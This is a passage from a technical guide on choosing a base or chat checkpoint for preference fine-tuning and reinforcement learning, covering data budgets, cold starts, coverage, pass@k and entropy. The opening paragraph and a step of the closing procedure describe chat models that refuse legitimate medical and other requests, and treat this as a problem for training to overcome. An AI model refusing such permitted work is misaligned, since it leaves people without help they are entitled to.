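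Developers rarely publish the preference data used to train a chat model or the rules behind its refusals. When the chat model also serves as the reference, the objective penalizes moving away from those refusals. Suppose it refuses a legitimate medical question 999 times in 1,000. At β = 0.1, the reward for answering must be 0.69 higher than the reward for refusing to make the two equally likely in the exact solution. If the starting model instead answered one time in five, a gap of 0.14 would be enough. In reinforcement learning, the model that almost always refuses would also produce very few answers to reward.

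The chat model's fixed template and style cause less trouble if the developer keeps them than if the product needs different ones. Measured gains can also overstate the improvement if the evaluation understated what the chat model could do before preference fine-tuning.

A chat checkpoint suits a developer with little data whose task resembles ordinary assistant work.

### Dividing a budget between examples and preferences

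A team that starts from a base model has to decide how to divide its data budget between example answers, used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this split with over 1,000 fine-tuning runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school math problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none used for SFT.

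The main experiments used the Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B base models. Each run made two passes over the SFT data, then two passes over the preference data using DPO. To save compute, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They trained and tested models on each task separately. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers against reference answers, and automatic checks scored the other two tasks.

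Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more preference data. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The pattern was similar with KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

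These comparisons count an SFT example and a preference pair as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also estimated real prices. With GPT-4o, they paid $0.0023 for each written math solution and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. For human work they cite $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer and $0.67 for a judgement. At those prices, and taking $0.75 for a human answer, a budget of 10,000 examples costs:

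| SFT share | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Human annotation | GPT-4o annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | $7,500 | $23.00 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 7,500 | $6,900 | $14.00 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | $6,780 | $12.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | $6,700 | $11.00 |

Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75, so human annotation would be nearly the whole cost. The calculation assumes the prompts are free. SFT becomes more attractive if example answers cost much less than judgements, for instance when a company already has thousands of good replies on file.

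### The cold-start problem

The cheapest option in the table, running DPO directly on a base model, works poorly. Raghavendra and colleagues found that it brought little or no improvement on any task for the smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, summaries and instruction following eventually improved with more data, but mathematics improved only modestly. They call this the cold-start problem.

To see how much SFT would solve this problem, they fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and used none, 100 or 1,000 of them for SFT. Instruction following improved gradually as the SFT share rose. Mathematics improved sharply, and using less than 10% of the budget for SFT raised results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 15 to 20%. At the prices above for human data, replacing 1,000 preference pairs with 1,000 written answers adds $80 to the $6,700 cost.

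One test problem shows what each stage contributed. One pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and the two pairs together cost $5 less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104.

- The base model answered in a single sentence that the boots cost $200.
- After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model began to set up an equation and then repeated one meaningless line of arithmetic.
- After SFT on 1,000 examples, it worked in the required steps but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and answered $94.
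- After SFT on 1,000 examples and DPO on 9,000 pairs, it answered $104 in the required format.

Over 50 answers, the average length after SFT and DPO was 446 characters, close to the training solutions' average of 457. After DPO alone, the average was 568.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model. The base model often answers a math problem with a word or a phrase, even when the prompt asks for steps. Step-by-step solutions are therefore improbable under the reference, and DPO penalises the policy for moving towards them. A little SFT makes such solutions probable, so the fine-tuned model is a more suitable reference.

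This explanation seems incomplete, because lowering β in their test improved the math scores only slightly, even though it lets the policy move further from the base model. The preference data may explain more. Both answers in each math pair came from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had already had SFT on 1,000 math solutions, so most of the answers were probably written in steps. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so it gets little information about a format they share, whereas SFT raises the probability of that format directly.

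The design also favoured the runs that began with SFT, since their reference model resembled the model that had written the pairs. The learning rate for DPO was a tenth of the rate for SFT, which gave a run without SFT less chance to move away from the base model. The practical advice still holds, because teams often buy or borrow preference data that their base model did not write. It is still unknown how badly DPO would stall on a base model's own answers.

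### Intern-S1's comparison of base and chat starts

*Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model with 241 billion weights, which Shanghai AI Laboratory built by continuing to pretrain Qwen3 on 5 trillion tokens before SFT and reinforcement learning. To choose a starting point, the team first compared four routes on a small model, fine-tuning the base and instruction versions, each with and without continued pretraining.

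The instruction version did slightly better overall, but only because it scored higher on the coding benchmark. The team's explanation is that the two versions end up level when post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has, but the instruction version keeps a lead when post-training adds new ones. They guess that the small model's developers had added new coding abilities this way.

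The team also worried that the instruction version would produce too narrow a range of answers for reinforcement learning. On a set of math prompts, entropy was 0.19 for the fine-tuned base model and 0.15 for the instruction model after continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The two models therefore differed in continued pretraining as well as in their starting point. The team expected to offset an entropy difference of this size by adjusting the reinforcement learning settings, a judgement based on experience rather than on a comparison of full runs.

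Training a chat model on trillions more tokens can overwrite much of its style and many of its refusals. Preference training on 60,000 pairs changes far less, so a developer who plans only preference training should expect more of that style and more of those refusals to remain.

### Task-specific SFT before reinforcement learning

A developer who chooses a chat checkpoint must still decide whether to fine-tune it on examples of the task before reinforcement learning. Two 2026 studies tested this with group-relative methods, in which the policy generates several answers to each prompt and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If all the answers in a group are equally bad, the group provides no training signal.

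Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct to turn written descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. An automatic evaluation rejected invalid diagrams and scored the rest from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and agreement with a reference diagram. The SFT runs used 1,552 examples. With all three scores weighted equally, the results on 105 test descriptions were:

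| Training | Valid diagrams | Syntax | Readability | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RL only | 88 | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 |
| Llama, SFT then RL | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Qwen, RL only | 94 | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 |
| Qwen, SFT then RL | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |

Without SFT, Llama settled into a narrow range of diagrams that broke many of the rules. Rombach and colleagues suggest that its early attempts were so uniformly poor that comparing them produced only noise. Qwen could already handle the output format, and SFT made no significant difference to the syntax or readability of its diagrams. After SFT, they matched the reference diagrams less closely, perhaps because the model had learned to copy patterns from the training examples.

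Rombach and colleagues call SFT "indispensable" for Llama, but their other runs make that doubtful. With a mathematically identical but separately programmed version of the same reward, Llama reached 0.839 on syntax without SFT, although only 39 diagrams were valid. With a reward that emphasised agreement with the reference, Llama produced 93 valid diagrams without SFT and 38 with SFT. The choice of reward, and perhaps chance differences between runs, mattered about as much as the starting point.

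Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained Qwen3.6 27B to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme. They ran the same reinforcement learning from the off-the-shelf model and from a distilled checkpoint, which they had fine-tuned on about 8,000 conversations conducted by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also judged the results, on 500 real conversations:

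| Model | Text answers with hallucinations | Customer's need addressed | Cases answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf, untrained | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Distilled checkpoint | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| RL from off-the-shelf model | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| RL from distilled checkpoint | 9.4% | 74.2% | 77.0% |

The difference in hallucinations between the last two rows is only a few answers. The off-the-shelf start had a clear advantage in how often the agent answered customers in text, rather than passing them on, asking a question or ending the conversation. The distilled start was somewhat better at addressing customers' needs. Stoianov and colleagues think that SFT passed on some of GPT-5.5's tendencies in choosing between these four outcomes, and that reinforcement learning only partly changed them. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so these tendencies must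 have persisted through the starting weights alone.

The company deployed the agent that started from the off-the-shelf model. In a live test, it closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the older bot. The team did not test the agent with the distilled start live, so nobody knows which would have served customers better. The table also illustrates why scores after SFT are a poor guide to later gains, because the off-the-shelf model began with five times the distilled checkpoint's hallucination rate and finished level with it.

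Task SFT can improve results on one benchmark even when the average score falls. In the *PEARL* experiments with a 4-billion-parameter chat model, reinforcement learning reached an average of 70.4 without SFT and 69.6 with it. On MAMO-C, one of the benchmarks in that average, SFT raised the score from 64.0 to 76.6.

### DPO with and without SFT first

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) might seem to show no cold-start problem. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, a base model with 124 million weights, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, SFT alone 89.9%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. They ran each version once and do not treat the differences as statistically significant.

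The task explains the result. The model chose between two labels through a classification layer, so it had no answer format to learn. The preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the other one, and the loss in the paper has no reference model. If the correct label has probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{p}{1 - p}\Big)$$

At β = 1 this equals $-\log p$, which is the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used a β of 0.2, which changes the shape of the loss but not what the model learns from it. DPO worked here without SFT because it trained the model in nearly the same way as SFT would have.

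Longer answers gave the opposite result, even with a chat model as the start. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, wanted Qwen2.5 3B Instruct to adapt its answers to adults or children. They had 4,000 example answers from GPT-5.1. For DPO, they paired these as preferred answers with saved answers from the model being trained. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model with the original:

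| Training | Wins against the original model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 46.9% | 42.4–51.5% |
| SFT only | 79.0% | 75.7–81.9% |
| SFT then DPO | 82.0% | 78.9–84.7% |

DPO alone brought no measurable improvement, and after SFT it added little at most. The starting model could already hold a conversation, so a lack of instruction tuning does not explain this result. The preferred answers came from a much stronger model and were probably unlike anything the starting model would normally write. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, using helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, reached a 72.4% win rate without any SFT. A chat model can therefore also have a cold-start problem when the preference data come from elsewhere.

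Olmo 3 shows that SFT on a stronger model's answers does not always help. Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the SFT checkpoint of their reasoning model, using answers from Qwen3 32B, and scores fell on every test. Scores rose when they instead used the same answers as the preferred responses in DPO pairs, with a weaker model's answers as the rejected ones. The Olmo checkpoint had already learned from a very large set of worked solutions, so it may have had little left to gain from imitation, while the small Qwen model had a lot to gain because the style of answer was new to it.

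### What separates the cases

Many of these results depend on how closely the starting model's usual answers match the required ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers were too far from valid process diagrams, and those of PEARL's base model were too far from the format its solver needed. The larger Qwen model in the process study was close enough. The labels "base" and "chat" indicate this distance only roughly, since a chat model's answers can be far from an unusual format and a base model's can be close to plain prose.

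The choice of checkpoint also depends on the kind of feedback. SFT can teach a model answers it would never have produced, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers it does produce. DPO on another model's answers can make unfamiliar answers more probable, but its loss doesn't guarantee this. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the starting model together with the task and the feedback.

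Whether more SFT is worthwhile depends on the quality of the examples. If better answers are possible and the reward scores them higher, heavy SFT may limit how much the policy improves, as seems to have happened in the customer-support study. The survey describes several attempts to limit this damage. One, called Rejuvenation, merges an overtrained SFT checkpoint with its base model and resets selected neurons so that the model can learn again.

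### Availability and licences

Developers of open-weight models often release the base model alongside the chat model, as Barolo notes. But Meta released Llama 3.3 70B only as a chat model, and Alibaba published no base version of the largest Qwen3 model, which Intern-S1 builds on. The available checkpoints may therefore determine which stage a team starts from before it runs any experiments.

| Family | Base weights | SFT checkpoint | Licence |
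|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Ministral 3 | Yes | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3 | Up to 14B, and the 30B mixture-of-experts model | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | No | Google's terms, with a list of prohibited uses |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | No | Meta's community licence |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and lets developers release modified models under their own terms. Google's terms for Gemma 3 require anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to pass on the use restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires the name of a distributed derivative to begin with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta.

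Licence terms can also differ within a model family. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 7B under an Apache licence, but Qwen2.5 3B, the model used in the study of answers for adults and children, has a research licence that excludes commercial use. A developer who tests an idea on the 3B model and then wants to sell the result has to start again from another checkpoint.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Rule out checkpoints whose licence does not fit the product.** Then see whether the family offers base weights at the size needed.
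2. **Try the chat checkpoint first.** Give it a sample of real prompts in its own template. If it refuses legitimate requests, or its style or template conflicts with the product, consider the base model, provided that there are at least about 1,000 good example answers.
3. **Look at whether the answers can be graded and whether they vary.** *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises skipping task SFT only if the model already produces well-formed attempts, some right and some wrong.
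4. **If the attempts are unusable, add task SFT.** The guide suggests a few hundred to a few thousand good examples. Check the format afterwards, because Stoianov and colleagues found that SFT on a quarter of their conversations or less left the model unable to keep its tool calls valid.
5. **From a base model, never spend the whole budget on preferences.** With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, use them all for SFT. With more, give SFT between a tenth and a quarter and spend the rest on preference pairs.
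6. **Find out who wrote the preferred answers.** If they came from a much stronger model, fine-tune on some of them before DPO, or collect new pairs from the starting model's own answers.
7. **If an automatic check can measure success, use it as the reward.** The guide would then skip preference training altogether. The Olmo 3 results favour a round of DPO first, so a team that already has suitable pairs should try both.

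## Testing a checkpoint before training

Developers choosing among a few checkpoints usually run a benchmark and take the one with the highest score. Most benchmarks grade one answer per problem, so good answers that a model gives only occasionally hardly affect its score, even though reinforcement learning can build on them too.

Suppose checkpoint A has a 13.5% chance of solving each problem in a test. Checkpoint B always solves 80% of the problems and has a 0.03% chance of solving each of the others.

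| Chance of a correct answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| In one attempt (pass@1) | 13.5% | 80.0% |
| In 16 attempts (pass@16) | 90% | 80.1% |
| In 64 attempts (pass@64) | over 99.9% | 80.4% |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems. B scores far higher than A on pass@1, the usual benchmark score, and is the better model to deploy without further training. But B has little to gain from training, because it already answers most problems correctly every time and would get the rest right only about once in 3,000 attempts. A gives both right and wrong answers to every problem, so training can reinforce correct answers on all of them.

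### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, put this difference into a formula. Their coverage profile compares a checkpoint $\hat\pi$ with a target policy $\pi$ that gives the answers the developer wants:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of wanted answers to which the target gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. Despite the name, lower is better, because the formula counts answers the checkpoint fails to cover.

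In an example with four prompts, each prompt has one right answer, which the target always gives. The checkpoint gives these answers probabilities of 20%, 2%, 0.5% and 0.001%, so the ratios are 5, 50, 200 and 100,000. The profile is 3/4 at N = 16, 1/2 at N = 64 and 1/4 at N = 256. It then stays at 1/4 until N passes 100,000, and no realistic amount of sampling will produce the fourth answer.

N is also the number of answers drawn in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer with probability 1/N appears in N attempts about 63% of the time, and one that is ten times rarer appears about 10% of the time. The profile therefore shows roughly where best-of-N stops working. Chen and colleagues prove that, with a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target by an amount proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. They have no such proof for reinforcement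 learning. Some form of coverage seems necessary there too, but nobody knows the minimal conditions.

Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining and SFT minimise, can rank the worse starting checkpoint higher. It is the average negative log-probability of the wanted answers, so low losses on many easy problems can outweigh high losses on a few hopeless ones. In the opening example it is 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B, and lower is better, so B also scores better on this measure. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained small models on a graph reasoning task, where the KL divergence from the data kept improving during training while coverage could get worse. The divergence also grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not.

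The profile requires the target's probabilities, which nobody has for a real task. Pass@k is a practical substitute when answers can be checked automatically. For other tasks, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. It needs only a set of good held-out answers and each checkpoint's log-probabilities for them. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting the answers to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count as a share of all the answers, and the lowest score wins. With 500 answers and N = 16, if checkpoint A's highest count is 60 and B's is 15, then A scores 12% and B scores 3%, so B wins. On the graph task, the tournament picked better checkpoints for best-of-N than choosing the lowest divergence did. However, that is only one synthetic task, and the tournament cannot detect when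 every checkpoint gives a good answer too little probability.

### Success rates and the learning signal

In group-relative reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, only groups with both right and wrong answers carry a signal. With a success rate $p$ and $g$ answers per group, the chance of such a group is $1 - (1-p)^g - p^g$:

| Success rate on the prompt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
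|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

With 16 answers per prompt and a success rate of 2%, more than a quarter of the groups provide a training signal, so training is slow but workable. At a success rate of 0.02%, 1,000 prompts would yield about three useful groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates the success rate below which more than half the groups are useless. It is 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32.

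These figures apply to single prompts, and an average over prompts can mislead. A model with an average success rate of 2% may have a 2% chance on every prompt, or it may always succeed on one prompt in fifty and always fail on the rest, in which case it produces no useful groups.

### When more SFT raises the score and lowers the result

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how to predict the outcome of training. The researchers used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights, first with SFT on worked solutions and then with group-relative reinforcement learning on math problems. They scored each model on seven math benchmarks before and after the reinforcement learning.

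For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a higher score after SFT tended to go with a higher final score, but the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

Repeating the same examples caused much of the mismatch between scores after SFT and scores after reinforcement learning. Eight epochs of SFT gave better scores than two, but worse results after reinforcement learning. With Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct, the SFT score kept rising for up to four epochs, but the final score stopped improving after two. With the Qwen3 4B base model, SFT substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the final score. Training on short worked solutions had a similar effect. Scores rose quickly during SFT because these solutions are close to what the model already writes, but models trained on solutions of varied length usually scored higher after reinforcement learning.

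With the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning, so avoiding repeated examples altogether would be a mistake.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. They tried pass@64 and the loss on held-out examples from the SFT dataset, which starts to climb when a model overfits. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the final score, where 1 means the measure ranks the models in the same order as their final scores.

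| What differed between the models | Starting model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

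Held-out loss has no entry in the lower rows because each set of examples has its own held-out data, and losses on different data are not comparable. This also explains why loss can be useful here even though Chen and colleagues warn against it. Among models with the same ancestor and the same SFT data, a rising loss is a sign of overtraining, but it is little help in comparing two checkpoints with different histories.

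All the models in the table had chat training before the extra SFT. Kang and colleagues left the Qwen3 models out of the table because their final scores barely differed, whatever SFT they had received. So the test can separate candidates only if their final scores differ enough for the choice to matter. The researchers studied only mathematics and one family of algorithms, and they did not test DPO.

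Estimating pass@64 from exactly 64 answers gives a noisy result. The standard method draws more answers, $n$, counts the correct ones, $c$, and computes the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 128 answers to a problem are correct, pass@64 is 75%. Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem. Sampling that many answers takes a while when solutions are long, but each of their reinforcement learning runs took up to five days.

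### Screening by entropy

Aphale and Liu found that checkpoints with similar pass@64 can still train differently. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, on 5,000 programming problems for between one and nearly six epochs, and ran the same reinforcement learning from five checkpoints. Pass@64 was between 90% and 93% at all five, but the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities differed.

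| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before and after RL, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% → 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% → 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% → 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% → 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% → 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point. Aphale and Liu attribute this to a vicious circle in which a model with low entropy writes nearly the same answer eight times, all eight fail, and the policy gets no signal to help it recover. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, pass@1 had fallen to 2% by step 200, and about 85% of groups gave no training signal.

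The last column shows that, with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 fell during reinforcement learning from all five starting points, so the entropy ranking here mostly shows which checkpoint lost the least. The proposed cutoff of 0.18 also worked poorly. It flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which finished best on the larger sample. In the run used to set the cutoff, it passed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which finished second to last. On this evidence, a developer would have done at least as well by preferring checkpoints trained for fewer epochs.

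When Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the problem did not recur. The model solved 35% to 41% of problems at the first attempt, far above the 8.3% threshold, and all four starting checkpoints finished within about four points of each other. Entropy matters most when a model is already close to having too few successes.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that a checkpoint will train well either. Aphale and Liu raised entropy with label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every token. The resulting checkpoint had the highest pass@1 of all, at 60%, but its pass@10 never rose above 21% during reinforcement learning. The extra probability went to arbitrary tokens instead of other plausible solutions.

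Other studies also find a best amount of SFT, but that amount varies widely. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), where models learn to navigate screens, the checkpoint from the first epoch began reinforcement learning with lower rewards but ended with the highest. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) reports the best results from epochs 8 and 10, where entropy was moderate; entropy was high at epoch 4 and collapsed at epochs 12 and 14. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight model whose runs collapsed when started from the epoch-1 and epoch-16 checkpoints, even though the epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the one from epoch 8. Datasets differ in size, so epoch counts do not transfer between projects.

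Entropy is also a poor way to compare a base model with an SFT checkpoint. *DeReason* (2026) gives starting values of about 2.0 for a base model and 0.30 for the same model after SFT, but the base model's entropy dropped steeply in the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning and ended up lower than the SFT model's.

### SFT designed for what comes next

A different kind of SFT might produce a checkpoint that scores lower but is a better starting point. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models trained with different SFT losses on logic puzzles. On Qwen3 1.7B, the loss that gave the best score after SFT gave the worst score after reinforcement learning. Ranking the models by pass@k at large k did not always match their ranking after reinforcement learning either, so the near-perfect correlations in Kang's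 study may not hold when the candidates differ in their training loss.

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the solutions in the SFT data, which another model wrote, and those the student writes itself during reinforcement learning. A step that leads somewhere useful for the original writer may lead nowhere for the student, if the student would never continue in the same way. Their method, PEAR, therefore gives each token's loss a weight that depends on the rest of the solution:

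$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model that wrote the solution, $T$ is the solution's length and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose two tokens remain, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while $\pi_\theta$ gives them 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma$ at 1, the weight is 0.06/0.72, so the current token's loss is scaled to a twelfth of its usual value.

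In the best case, with Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles, PEAR raised pass@1 after reinforcement learning to 38.3%, from 13.1% with standard SFT. *PriFT* (2026), another method of reweighting SFT, beat the strongest alternative by five points after reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B. One of the alternatives scored higher than standard SFT before reinforcement learning but gained less from it. PEAR and *PriFT* are useful only to a team that makes its own SFT checkpoint, not to someone choosing among finished ones.

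### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

A checkpoint's pass@k predicts its score after training so well that some researchers think it sets an upper limit on that score. They believe reinforcement learning makes a model give its best answers more often, which they call sharpening, but adds no solutions that the starting model could not have produced.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

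For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could explain this pattern in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes leads to the right answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. The base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also report the same trend in code, where a lucky guess is less likely to pass. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

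Some later results don't fit this picture. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion weights, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) measured a rise in pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as sharpening, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake did not get clearer during training. The rise in pass@256 could equally be a small extension of what the model can solve. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a pass@256 of only 23%, so raising the success rate to 2% looks like a new ability at k = 256 but like sharpening at k = 10,000.

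*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Reinforcement learning leaves the base model's internal features largely unchanged, so it mostly improves accuracy on problems that were already easy for the model. Training on hard problems can help the model solve more of them, but it also makes the model fail some easy ones it used to solve. Whether pass@k rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

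#### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of the ceiling for a simplified language model with fixed features and one correct answer per prompt. If the base model gives the correct answer probability α, the number of graded answers needed for training grows in proportion to 1/α. This number is manageable when α is one in a hundred. But if the base model does no better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with answer length. For a 20-token answer with ten options per token, α is one in 10²⁰.

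The barrier comes from grading only the finished answer. With a reward after every token, the policy can correct the first token before it has ever got the last one right. In the worst case, the requirement then grows with the number of tokens times the number of options. Ignoring factors common to both cases, that is 200 in this example instead of 10²⁰.

#### Controlled starting probabilities

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the same idea on real models by setting the starting probability themselves. The models had to produce one exact line from the film *Forrest Gump* and received a reward only for the complete line. The researchers first taught some of the models the line through SFT.

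| Starting model | Probability before RL | Probability after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, taught the line | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, taught the line | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Clay and colleagues call the run at 0.48% a failure, but a rise to 10% looks more like a run that stopped too soon.

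Clay and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on a single competition problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.2% when they rewarded only the final answer, and to 92.2% when they gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. They conclude that detailed rewards can teach a model new behaviour. That is hard to judge from this result, because the model could already solve the problem. When they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate stayed at 0% even with partial credit, although it relearned some of the steps. Also, few tasks have a marking scheme written for one known solution.

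Training runs that started with success rates of 3.5% on the film line and 3.9% on the math problem had very different results, even though they used the same kind of reward. A starting success rate can rule out a checkpoint, but it doesn't predict how quickly training will progress.

#### Component skills and whole solutions

A model that never produces a whole solution may still have all the skills it requires. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether having those skills is enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. The models learned two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The test problems required two to four operations in a row. The table shows pass@1 on 150 of these problems before and after each model received the same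 reinforcement learning.

| SFT before RL | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| F only, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% |

The models in the second row carried out each operation perfectly, but Qwen3 never combined the operations and so never earned a reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for it to start learning. The models in the last row failed almost every test of G by itself but still improved, because they sometimes used G correctly within a whole solution. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that testing component skills predicts anything that testing whole solutions doesn't. Testing the skills can still help in deciding what to do about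 a checkpoint that fails, because a model that has the skills needs examples that combine them, while one that lacks them needs to learn them first.

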